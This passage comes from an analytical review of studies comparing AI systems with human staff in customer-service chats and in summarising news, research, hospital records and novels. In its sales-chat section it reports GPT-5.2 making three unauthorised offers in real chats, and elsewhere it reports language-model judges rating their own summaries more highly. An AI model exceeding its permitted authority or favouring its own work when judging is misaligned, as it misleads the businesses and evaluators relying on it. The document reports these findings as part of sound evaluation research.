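A more recent trial let the AI work without a supervisor, but the task was selling, and the head of the company behind the AI ran the study. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Twenty of the trial's websites, mostly for hotels, holiday rentals and furniture shops, already had staff answering live chats. From May to September 2026, software randomly assigned their visitors to Javo, the site's own staff or other arms of the trial. The 59 staff had typically been in the job for about two years.

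During staffed hours, 11.26 per cent of visitors who started a chat with Javo went on to buy, book or become a qualified lead, compared with 11.20 per cent of those who started one with staff. Satisfaction was 4.42 out of 5 for Javo and 4.43 for staff. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

Given the margin of error, Javo could be anywhere from 5 per cent worse than the staff to 6 per cent better. The visitors who chatted may also have differed between the two groups, because one chat window announced an AI and the other showed a person's first name. Nobody registered the study in advance or independently reviewed its statistics. The paper's plan counts a shortfall of up to 10 per cent as matching the staff, but its results use a limit of 7 per cent. Javo passes on either figure, but registration is meant to prevent such discrepancies. The result is promising evidence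 about chat-based selling, but someone with no stake in the product needs to repeat the study.

General-purpose models might not have done as well. Across all 100 websites in the study, Javo converted 21.6 per cent more of the visitors it chatted with than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did. GPT-5.2 had the same tools and a prompt that included advice from a sales trainer.

Javo told visitors that it was an AI, a disclosure that used to reduce sales sharply. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to highly structured sales calls from a chatbot or a person. When customers weren't told that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they were told before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent. The chatbot was equally capable in both cases, so the fall reflects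 how customers felt about machines.

Companies are becoming less able to hide their use of AI from customers. Tannenbaum cites a 2018 Californian law on disclosing bots and the European Union's AI Act, whose transparency duties for systems that talk to people apply from 2 August 2026. Javo's results may mean that customers mind talking to a bot less than they did in 2019, or that people who dislike bots saw the announcement and didn't start a chat.

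Machines have done worse when the customer has to give something up. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that phoned people who were late with their repayments. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to an AI caller for the first few days and others to human callers throughout. By the fifth day, the share of overdue money collected was 12 percentage points lower in the AI group. People then took over all the cases and closed most of the gap, but about 0.8 percentage points remained after a month and barely shrank over the following year. Borrowers were less likely to promise the AI that they would pay, and more likely to break the promises they made to it. The AI callers date from around 2021 and had trouble understanding speech, so the size of the gap is out of date, but people may continue to feel less bound by a promise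 to a machine.

### AI that advises the staff

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) is the best-known study of AI in customer service. It followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The AI, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, showed suggested replies and relevant documents only to the agents, who could use, edit or ignore them.

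The company introduced the system gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had only two trainers and a limited budget. During the rollout, some members of a team had the AI and others didn't, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare how agents' results changed after they got access with how results changed over the same months for agents still without it. Managers chose who went first, which makes this weaker evidence than a randomised trial, although several checks gave similar results.

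With the AI, agents resolved 0.30 more problems per hour, a rise of 15 per cent from an average of 1.97. Nearly all of the gain came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, from an average of 43 minutes, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, from 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Customer satisfaction did not change. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, resolving about 30 per cent more problems per hour, while the quality of the best agents' work fell slightly.

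Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a similar pattern in a randomised trial on Taobao in early 2024. Of 5,940 agents in their first year, about half received an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with access identified the problem 7.9 per cent faster, but their chats were only 1.1 per cent shorter. Their ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The effects were small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. In the chats where access led agents to use a suggestion, ratings rose by an estimated 0.184 points. The share of customers who returned within three days with the same problem didn't change.

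The top fifth of agents on Taobao received lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back. Ni and colleagues found that top agents who used the assistant spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly, so the advice itself may have been fine. Both studies can also be read as showing that the AI's advice was better than a beginner's judgement but worse than an expert's. Both assistants relied on models far weaker than today's, and neither study shows how the AI would have done by itself.

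### Klarna hires people again and keeps the AI

Customer Experience Dive (2025), a trade publication, gives a more complicated history of Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, than the usual story that it replaced customer service staff with AI and regretted it. In 2024, while preparing to go public, Klarna introduced an AI agent, laid off workers and paused hiring. In May 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again, on what its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, called an "Uber type" model. He said customers should always have the option of speaking to a person.

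Klarna kept using the AI. A spokesperson said that month that it handled two-thirds of enquiries and that repeat issues had fallen by 25 per cent since its launch. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that in 2026 Klarna gave some early users another AI assistant, for shopping, bookings and returns.

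All of these performance figures come from Klarna. "The work of 853 agents" presumably refers to the number of enquiries handled, and a bot can handle many enquiries badly. The company also reported that customers were as satisfied with the AI as with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that customers had complained of generic answers and of an AI that couldn't deal with complicated questions. Both accounts could be right, because many of Klarna's enquiries are simple and repetitive. If the AI handles those while people handle the disputes, similar satisfaction ratings don't show that the AI is as skilled as the human agents.

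Klarna's accounts provide a partial check on the savings. The company spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up 19 per cent from $42 million a year earlier. Its active users increased by 32 per cent over the same year, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth. This is consistent with AI doing a lot of useful routine work, but not with it having replaced the department.

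### What managers have done and what customers want

Klarna's cuts were unusual. The research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed 275 heads of customer service. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21 per cent of them had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7 per cent over 18 months. If the other organisations made no such cuts, the average over the whole sample was about 3.5 per cent, ignoring differences in the organisations' size. Hiring freezes were more common, at 45 per cent.

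Seven per cent of the leaders said their organisations had rehired people after earlier reductions, and another 11 per cent planned to within 18 months. If all the rehiring took place in organisations that had cut staff because of AI, a third of those organisations have already reversed at least part of the cut. Gartner's analysts attribute such reversals to managers who cut jobs based on expected results. Headcount is a slow and indirect measure of what AI can do, since a company may keep staff out of caution or dismiss them out of optimism.

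A separate survey of 3,566 customers by Gartner (2026), carried out in February and March 2026, found that 87 per cent thought it essential that companies using generative AI in customer service offer access to a human agent. Half said that such AI made their interactions easier. These answers are compatible, since a person may be glad to change a delivery date by chatbot and still want to reach a human if it misunderstands.

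The 87 per cent figure measures what customers want, and a very capable bot might not change it much. Other answers in the survey depend more on how bots have performed. Gibson (2026) reports in *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* that 49 per cent of customers would have been willing to use a company's chatbot, but only 7 per cent had used one in their most recent contact. Only 27 per cent would try one again after a bad experience, so a company that greatly improved its bot this year would still have to persuade customers who gave up on the old one to come back.

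Customers were also about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT, as the company's own chatbot, so they evidently don't object to AI itself. Although ChatGPT can't look up their order, they may have found that it explains a router's settings better than the manufacturer's chatbot does.

### Poor human service, and bots that can't say yes

The human standard in these comparisons is often low. Before the assistant was introduced in Ni and colleagues' trial, customers gave one or two stars out of five to 35 per cent of the chats they rated. Over the whole study, 38 per cent of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days. Only about 15 per cent of customers left a rating, and they may not be typical, but the repeat-contact figure covers all chats. The agents were all fairly new, which is normal in this work: Brynjolfsson and colleagues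 cite industry estimates that 60 per cent of contact centre agents leave each year.

At the American software company, by contrast, agents resolved 82 per cent of problems without AI. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two companies measure success differently and deal with different problems. Still, a bot could match Taobao's newcomers but perform much worse than the software company's staff. Whether automated service is "far below human quality" therefore depends heavily on which of these people would otherwise have answered.

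A bot may also fail to resolve a case because the company has not given it the necessary permissions. Suppose a customer's parcel never arrived, and the bot can read the tracking record but cannot issue refunds. Even if it interprets the case correctly, it can only apologise and transfer the customer, which lowers its resolution rate. A new employee without permission to give refunds would have to do the same. Human agents on Taobao sometimes had to contact the seller or wait for approval before they could offer a solution.

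Companies have some reason to limit their bots' powers. AI agents sometimes got refunds wrong in simulation, and Tannenbaum's audit of real sales chats found three unauthorised offers by GPT-5.2 and none by Javo. A fair comparison would give the bot and the employee the same powers and count the costly mistakes of both. Otherwise a shop could raise its bot's resolution rate without changing the AI, just by letting it refund any lost parcel worth less than $20.

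## Summarising articles and reports

Unlike a refund, a summary has no single correct version for a program to check, so researchers rely on judges.

### Two summaries of one news item

Researchers commonly judge summaries on four qualities. Two of them, faithfulness and informativeness, came up in the first section. Coherence is how well organised and readable a summary is, and conciseness is how well it avoids repetition and padding. Here is a made-up news item:

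> For three months, a hospital gave 40 nurses a twenty-minute nap break on night shifts. The nurses said they felt less tired, but they made as many medication errors as before. The hospital will end the scheme in June because it cannot find staff to cover the breaks.

And here are two summaries of it:

- **A:** A hospital trial has found that short naps leave night-shift nurses less tired and keep patients safer, giving hospitals a simple way to look after their staff.
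- **B:** Forty night nurses given nap breaks felt less tired. Medication errors same. Ends June, no cover staff.

Summary A is coherent but unfaithful, because its claim that the errors fell is false. It also leaves out the end of the scheme. Summary B is faithful, informative and concise, but choppy. Someone who hadn't read the news item would probably prefer A.

### The case that the problem is solved

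Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, concluded that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. They tested three OpenAI models, including GPT-4, on single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogue, computer code, and English news summarised in Chinese. For each type of material, two graduate students compared pairs of summaries of 50 texts. The students preferred the OpenAI models' summaries to the human ones for every type. Other annotators found 43 sentences in GPT-4's summaries that contradicted the source or added something to it, compared with 151 in the human ones.

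The human summaries were weak competition, though. Pu and colleagues collected them in the same way as older datasets, which reuse text that nobody wrote as a proper summary. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) describes two of these datasets. One uses the bullet points that accompany CNN and Daily Mail articles online, and the other uses the bold opening of BBC articles. For the Chinese test, Pu and colleagues put their English news summaries through Google Translate and had a student correct the result.

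In Zhang and colleagues' study, judges rated only 37 per cent of the opening sentences of BBC articles as faithful summaries, against 97 per cent of the summaries from the best OpenAI model tested. An opening sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so it can be true and still be judged unfaithful. The researchers therefore paid freelance writers to summarise 100 articles. Judges rated the model and the freelancers about equal overall, but each judge consistently preferred one or the other, so a different panel could have produced a different result.

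Summaries of research papers gave a similar result. Fonseca and Cohen (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?*, showed evaluators one human summary and two by language models for each of 30 papers. The models' summaries received 83 per cent of the votes for best summary. Random voting would have given them 67 per cent, because models wrote two of every three summaries. Fonseca and Cohen said they were not claiming the models' summaries were superior.

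### A larger test in 2026

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, with newer models and a larger test. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5. The material was research papers to be explained to the public, groups of news articles about the same event, recorded conference talks, European Union laws in 24 languages, and Chinese web novels.

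For each of 1,820 texts, three people read six unlabelled summaries, one written by a person and five by the models. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. They ranked the human summary above the model's in 66 to 90 per cent of pairings, depending on the model. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness. On coherence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries. On conciseness, only Gemini's scores differed from those of the human summaries by more than chance would explain.

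Liu and colleagues also tested whether better instructions would help the models, on a smaller set of 120 texts. The normal instructions were detailed and specific to each type of text. The alternatives were a single sentence asking for a summary, a request to list the main claims and their evidence before writing, and a request to correct a first draft. The table shows the share of pairings in which the human summary scored higher on each quality.

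| Quality | Normal instructions | One sentence | Listing claims first | Correcting a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 71% | 75% | 66% | 69% |
| Faithfulness | 68% | 74% | 65% | 64% |
| Coherence | 42% | 50% | 42% | 44% |
| Conciseness | 49% | 53% | 54% | 56% |

Both more elaborate methods narrowed the human lead in content but did not eliminate it. A person who just types "summarise this" gets a somewhat worse summary than these models can produce.

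The mistakes can be hard to spot without knowing the paper, because the sentences containing them read well. Liu and colleagues asked the five models to write an abstract of the *Not Dead Yet* paper and found eight errors in the abstracts. Claude gave the number of language measures as eight instead of seven and named the wrong statistic for agreement between judges. GPT-5.4 misreported which model came closest to the human summaries.

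### What a single rating hides

Liu and colleagues think earlier studies favoured the models partly because they asked judges for one overall preference. A judge notices fluent prose at once but has to check the source to find an error or an omission. A hurried judge may therefore give coherence too much weight, as a reader of the nap story would by choosing summary A.

Some arithmetic suggests this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a model trails the human by 0.4 points on both informativeness and faithfulness, leads by 0.2 on coherence and ties on conciseness. If we leave out conciseness, the model wins overall only when the judge gives coherence more than two-thirds of the weight. Liu and colleagues' own judges also ranked the summaries overall, and they clearly favoured the human ones. Scoring the four qualities first may have made the judges more careful. But the human summaries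 in this study were also much better than recycled bullet points, and many of the texts were longer and harder. Those differences probably account for more of the reversal than the rating method.

### True facts from outside the source

Someone summarising the nap trial for the public might explain that medication errors include giving a patient the wrong dose, which is true but isn't in the news item. A checker who has only the news item would mark this explanation as unsupported, just as they would an invented claim that the scheme cost £90,000.

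This affects the error counts from 2023. By Pu and colleagues' percentages, about 107 of the 151 faulty human sentences and about 17 of GPT-4's 43 added information that was not in the source. Excluding these leaves about 44 for the human summaries and 26 for GPT-4, a much smaller gap. For computer code, the human count falls from 46 to about five, and GPT-4's from nine to about six. Some of the additions may have been false, so the fair count lies somewhere between the two sets of figures.

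Liu and colleagues used four automatic fact-checkers, which split a summary into separate claims and look for evidence for each one. When the checkers could use both the source and the web, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models' summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the checkers could use only the source, human summaries still led by about 0.06 on four of the five types of text, but on the research papers they scored 0.689 and the models' summaries averaged 0.741.

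The instructions invited writers to explain technical terms when summarising the research papers, but prohibited outside information in summaries of the other four types of text. Checking summaries only against the source was therefore fair for those four types but not for the research papers. Searching the web is flawed for a different reason. The human summaries of the research papers were published news articles, so a search could find the article itself and count it as support for its own claims. The four source-only comparisons don't have this flaw, so the human lead in them is better evidence.

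### Language models as judges

Because human judging is slow, Liu and colleagues also had the five models score summaries of 11,499 texts. Their scores favoured the human summaries in 70 to 95 per cent of pairings, an even stronger preference than people showed. On individual qualities, each model's scores matched the majority view of human judges on 71.5 to 84.2 per cent of pairs.

Language models tend to favour their own writing, so these results exclude each model's ratings of its own summaries. Including those ratings cuts the human lead over Claude on faithfulness from 0.49 to 0.26 points. Since Claude was only one of five judges, it must have rated its own summaries more than a point higher than the other models did. The researchers also shuffled the summaries, because the order in which a model reads them can affect its ratings.

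One of the eight errors in the models' abstracts concerned this bias, and it shows how hard faithfulness is to judge. Gemini wrote that self-judging mainly raised the models' scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues marked this as wrong and said the bias affected coherence and conciseness. But their own figures suggest Gemini was about half right. Of these four scores, faithfulness rose most on average, by 0.14 points, and informativeness rose least, by 0.06, while coherence rose by 0.08 and conciseness by 0.07.

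### The writers, the judges and the length

The human summaries came from different kinds of writers, some of whom had an advantage. The summary of a conference talk was the abstract of the paper behind it, written by researchers who presumably knew more than they had time to say in the talk. The European Union publishes its own summaries of its laws, and editors wrote those of the novels.

To test writers with fewer advantages, Liu and colleagues paid 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries. The workers followed the same instructions as the models, had up to two hours for each text, and could consult reference works but not AI. For every type of text, their lead over the models on informativeness and faithfulness was 0.03 to 0.09 points larger than the original summaries' lead. This is probably the study's best evidence, because the models could not have seen these summaries in training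 and the writers were not specialists. But it comes from only 24 texts of each type, and two hours is very little time for a novel that may exceed 100,000 Chinese characters.

The judges were also crowd workers, all with at least an undergraduate education. To qualify, they had to score 20 texts much as an expert with a doctorate in the relevant field had. Of the 787 people who tried, 167 passed. The test screened out careless judges, but it also selected people who shared one expert's taste. The researchers later excluded judges whose scores came to differ too much from the others'. Ordinary readers might like the models' smooth prose more than these judges did.

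The study did not match the summaries for length, and people wrote shorter ones. This makes their lead on informativeness more impressive, since a longer summary has room for more information. When the models judged the summaries of research papers, the human lead on informativeness grew with the length of the paper, from 0.18 points for the shortest third to 0.54 for the longest third. The best models may summarise short articles nearly as well as a competent person.

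Liu and colleagues ran the models between March and May 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with the stronger models released since then. Gaps of less than half a point on a five-point scale could close quickly, so the study is good evidence about early 2026 but weaker evidence about the end of the year.

### Overstated science

The summary "Nap breaks make nurses less tired" overgeneralises the result of the made-up trial. It applies to all nurses everywhere, but the trial covered 40 nurses at one hospital, who said they felt less tired. Readers can easily miss this kind of error because the summary contains no invented detail that they could look up and disprove. In medicine, overgeneralisation could lead a doctor to expect a drug to work for patients unlike any in the drug's trial.

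Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared language models' summaries of research abstracts and articles with the originals and with digests by experts. The models tended to exaggerate claims and overgeneralise, according to *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026). The comparison with human digests matters because journalists and press officers also overstate research. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful. Liu and colleagues told their models to keep hedges such as "may be associated with", and people still scored higher for faithfulness on the research papers, but that score covers all errors, not just overgeneralisation.

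Akpinar and colleagues showed 69 readers who knew machine learning three abstracts for each paper: the original, a version edited by a language model, and one the model had written from the full paper. The readers couldn't reliably tell which was which. On average, they rated the edited abstracts highest and the fully generated ones lowest. The low ratings are weak evidence about current systems because the model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and old. But the high ratings for the edited versions suggest that even a weak model can improve a summary when a person has already chosen what to include.

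One-sentence summaries are the hardest test of choosing what to include. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) collected more than 35,000 short notes that researchers had written about papers they cited, and had five downloadable models summarise the abstracts of the same papers. Some of the models matched the researchers at picking out the important information, but were worse at putting it briefly and simply. The researchers' notes averaged 25 words. Although the models were given the length of each note, gpt-oss averaged 62 words and only Gemma 3, at 29, came close. By standard readability formulas, all five models' summaries were harder to read than the abstracts. Lyu and Ke had switched off the reasoning that some of these models can do before answering, which may have made the summaries somewhat worse.

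### Hospital summaries

Doctors often write summaries, usually under time pressure, so hospitals provide a realistic human baseline. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries written for patients leaving a Dutch hospital. It covered 292 cases from one week in April 2025, each with a doctor's summary and one that GPT-4o produced from the patient's notes. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which was which.

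The doctors' and the AI's summaries had the same median total score, 14 out of 15. The doctors' summaries were more complete and the AI's were more concise, and these differences cancelled out in the total. The clinicians also said whether they would trust each summary in routine care. Both reviewers trusted 95.5 per cent of the doctors' summaries and 85.3 per cent of the AI's. Both rejected nine of the AI's summaries and none of the doctors'.

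Brevity was part of the AI's problem. Its summaries averaged 124 words, while the doctors' averaged 204. Twenty of the AI's summaries scored very low for completeness, and half of those left out the course of the illness, which is a serious omission for the next doctor. The reviewers noticed no invented facts, but they couldn't see the patients' full records, so they would have had trouble catching a plausible one.

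The same model beat doctors at a shorter task. Emergency doctors often begin their notes with one sentence on the patient's history and current complaint. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had 21 emergency doctors compare such sentences by GPT-4o and by physicians in 99 cases. GPT-4o scored higher than the physicians on accuracy (4.18 to 3.40), completeness (3.69 to 3.25) and usefulness (3.88 to 3.21).

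The reviewers' overall preferences were closer. They chose GPT-4o's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties, a lead small enough to be due to chance. The accuracy scores may also be unfair to the physicians. Reviewers checked both sentences against the notes available to GPT-4o, but the physician had met the patient. Anything the patient said in person could look like an invention, just as the outside facts did in the source-only checks. Still, emergency doctors are interrupted about a dozen times an hour, and a model with no interruptions may plausibly read old notes more thoroughly.

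GPT-4o dates from 2024, so both studies probably understate what a hospital could get from AI now. Even this old model did well enough that its worst summaries matter more than its average ones. Doctors at the Dutch hospital now have to review and edit the AI's drafts, so they should catch some of the omissions if they have time to look.

### Questions about the news

Many people encounter AI summaries when they ask a chatbot about the news. In a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC, journalists at 22 broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 such answers from four AI assistants in June and July 2025. EBU (2025) reports that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue, which a BBC/EBU toolkit defines as something that could materially mislead the user. Serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or incorrect attribution,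 appeared in 31 per cent of answers, and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent.

Google's Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 per cent. The assistants had improved somewhat since a BBC study published in February 2025.

These figures don't show that the assistants are worse than people, because nobody marked journalists' articles by the same rules. A newspaper story might also lose marks for an unattributed claim. The assistants also had a harder job than summarising a given article. They had to find suitable sources first, and an assistant that faithfully summarises an outdated article still gives the wrong answer.

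DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared in 2026. Two smaller checks from August 2026 had conflicting results. In one, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. More than one model repeated the misinformation, in some cases even after Full Fact had published a correction.

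Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, using false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. For someone who would otherwise skim search results, a chatbot may therefore already be the safer choice, even if a careful journalist would do better than both.

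## Summarising books

Reading the original to check a summary takes a few minutes for a news article but nearly seven hours for a 100,000-word novel at an ordinary reading speed.

Novels are also harder to summarise because the meaning of an event can depend on something many pages away. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model was shown only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the heroine for her hand. The model summarised it as a proposal of marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. In a detective story, a clue may look trivial until the last chapter explains it. A character's growing love or resentment may appear as a series of small signs, each too minor to include in a summary of its own chapter.

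### Summarising the parts, then the summaries

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3, whose window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, was too small to fit a whole book. A program therefore cuts the book into short passages, and the model summarises each one, using its summaries of earlier passages as context. The program then joins about a dozen of these summaries, and the model summarises the result. This repeats until one summary is left. Each round shortens the text to between a fifth and a tenth of its length.

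Wu and colleagues trained the model on summaries written by paid workers and on the workers' choices between pairs of its own summaries. The workers needed to read only the passage or the summaries in front of them. Collecting the same data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

The test used 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. Two workers read each book, each wrote a summary, and then they rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 15 per cent of the best model's summaries received a 5 and more than 5 per cent a 6, scores that some human summaries also received. But the human summaries were much better on average, and the model's summaries often read like a list of events. Its best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* starts with the 2008 election victory and omits the childhood,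 marriage and early career that the best human summary describes.

The ratings are now only of historical interest, but merging summaries remained the standard method for several years. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared it with an alternative in which the model reads the passages in order and keeps revising a single running summary. A running summary should cope better with flashbacks, since the model always has the story so far. But at every step the model must decide what to add, what to drop and whether to rearrange the rest.

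Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise 100 recently published books in both ways. Four proofreaders, who did not see the books, marked whatever confused them and wrote a question about it, such as who the "mysterious man" in one summary was. They marked 840 problems in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The most common problem was missing information about a person, place or object. Others included unexplained motives, sudden jumps in time and contradictions.

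BooookScore automates this marking. A language model checks each sentence for eight types of problem, and the score is the share of sentences with none. A summary with four faulty sentences out of 40 therefore scores 90 per cent. The proofreaders agreed with 78 per cent of GPT-4's marks and with 80 per cent of one another's.

GPT-4 scored 89.1 per cent with merging and 82.5 per cent with a running summary. The gap depended partly on how often the model had to revise its summary. Claude 2's running summaries scored 78.6 per cent when it read 2,048 tokens at a time and 90.9 per cent when it read 88,000. Scores were already this high in 2023, so the measure probably can't distinguish today's best models.

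BooookScore also doesn't check summaries against the book, so a fluent summary of events that didn't happen could score 100 per cent. It doesn't capture everything readers want. The proofreaders preferred the detail in the running summaries in 83 per cent of comparisons, and chose the merged summaries overall by only 54 to 44 per cent.

### Reading the whole book at once

Many recent models have context windows of a million tokens or more, which is enough for almost any novel. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) estimates that *The Count of Monte Cristo*, at nearly half a million words, takes up about 600,000 tokens. A model with the whole book in its context window can in principle connect a clue in chapter 2 with its explanation in chapter 30.

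Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, found that models often summarised the beginning and end of a long text more faithfully than the middle, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". Splitting up the text didn't solve the problem, because both merging summaries of the parts and keeping a running summary made the results less faithful. Most of the texts were under 10,000 words, so the size of the effect may differ for novels.

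Chang and colleagues saw a similar failure with *A History of Burning*, a novel that follows several generations of an Indian family in Uganda. When Claude 2 summarised the book in chunks of 88,000 tokens, it left out the first generation's entire story and concentrated on the ending.

### What readers of the book noticed

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people who had already read suitable novels for pleasure, which avoided the cost of paying people to read them. Five models summarised 26 books published in 2023 or 2024, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers, who could consult the text, checked every claim and commented on each summary as a whole. A reader took about 11 hours to check the five summaries of one book and earned $200.

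The table shows how the readers judged the claims, excluding the few they couldn't verify, and the share of summaries they criticised for omitting something important.

| Model | Faithful claims | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Summaries with omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.7% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 15.5% | 4.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.2% | 11.4% | 7.6% | 80.8% |
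| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.1% | 13.0% | 10.5% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 70.0% | 16.7% | 10.5% | 65.4% |

Claude 3 Opus made about 23 claims per summary, and two of its summaries typically contained one false claim and three partly wrong ones between them. It could read 180,000 tokens at a time, enough for most of the books, but reading more at once didn't guarantee better results. GPT-4 Turbo read 100,000 tokens at a time, yet its summaries were no more faithful than those of GPT-4, which read 2,048, and readers complained more often about its omissions.

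Most of the false claims were about events or the state of a character or relationship. One summary said that a character's father was pressing him to join the family business, when in the book the father bribes people to get him his dream job. Refuting about half of the false claims required inference, because no single passage contradicted them. Some models also confused characters with people named in sections after the end of the story, such as the author's biography and dedications.

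Kim and colleagues then tested whether a language model could replace the readers. Their best automatic rater was Claude 3 Opus, which received the whole book and one claim at a time. Its F1 score for detecting false claims was only 0.48 out of 1. This score combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of its "false" verdicts that were right. Its F1 for recognising true claims was 0.95, but a rater that marked every claim true would have scored the same, because 654 of the 723 claims were true. Newer models may be much better raters.

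### From the main point to the details

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Lee, Deng and colleagues, 2025) made automatic checking easier by dividing it into small pieces. Its test, HAMLET, covers 16 recent novels. GPT-4o reads each book in sections of about 4,000 tokens and lists each section's facts at three levels. In one novel, the main point of a section is that Alix is uneasy about ghostwriting Sebastian's memoir because of a secret about Tyler. A supporting point is that Alix doubts the secret can stay hidden, and a detail is that River and Julie also know it.

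The model under test receives the whole book and has to answer a question based on one section. GPT-4o then checks which facts from a list the answer contains. In the researchers' sample, its decisions matched those of human experts 98 per cent of the time.

On questions about the plot, the six main models recalled 77 to 95 per cent of the main points, 43 to 64 per cent of the supporting points and 15 to 38 per cent of the details. On questions about deeper meaning, they recalled 11 to 27 per cent of the details. Their recall of details was up to ten percentage points lower for the middle of the book than for sections near the beginning or end.

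Low recall of details isn't necessarily a fault, since a good short answer leaves most of them out. No people answered the same questions for comparison. HAMLET's faithfulness scores are harder to interpret because the checker compared each sentence only with the one section behind the question. It approved only 45 to 64 per cent of the models' sentences, but it may have rejected true statements drawn from another chapter. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

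### Do models give too much weight to endings?

In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared summaries by newer models with summaries by people. They collected the Wikipedia plot summaries of 150 novels and had nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarise the same books. Another model, GPT-OSS 120b, then listed the summary sentences that described each chapter of each novel. This showed how much space each summary gave to each part of the story.

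The Wikipedia summaries covered the books fairly evenly, while most of the models concentrated more on the ending. The average sentence in a Wikipedia summary described a point 54 per cent of the way through the novel, compared with 57 per cent for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This average difference is small, but GPT 5.4's coverage rose sharply in the last part of the book. The bias towards endings was stronger in larger models, and also when models had the full text rather than only the title and author.

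The best models' summaries covered about as many chapters as Wikipedia's. GPT 5.4's left out 17 per cent of chapters, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 24 per cent and Wikipedia's 22 per cent. GPT 5.4's summaries were about a fifth longer than Wikipedia's, which makes it easier to mention every chapter.

To look for a cause, Hicke and colleagues examined the attention weights of a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. These weights govern how strongly the model draws on each part of the text as it writes. For *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the model gave the most weight to a chapter that the sentence described in 86 to 95 per cent of summary sentences, depending on the instructions. For *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, it did so in only 25 to 33 per cent. This model may therefore have more trouble finding the right chapter in a longer book, though results from four novels and one small model can't explain the behaviour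 of GPT 5.4.

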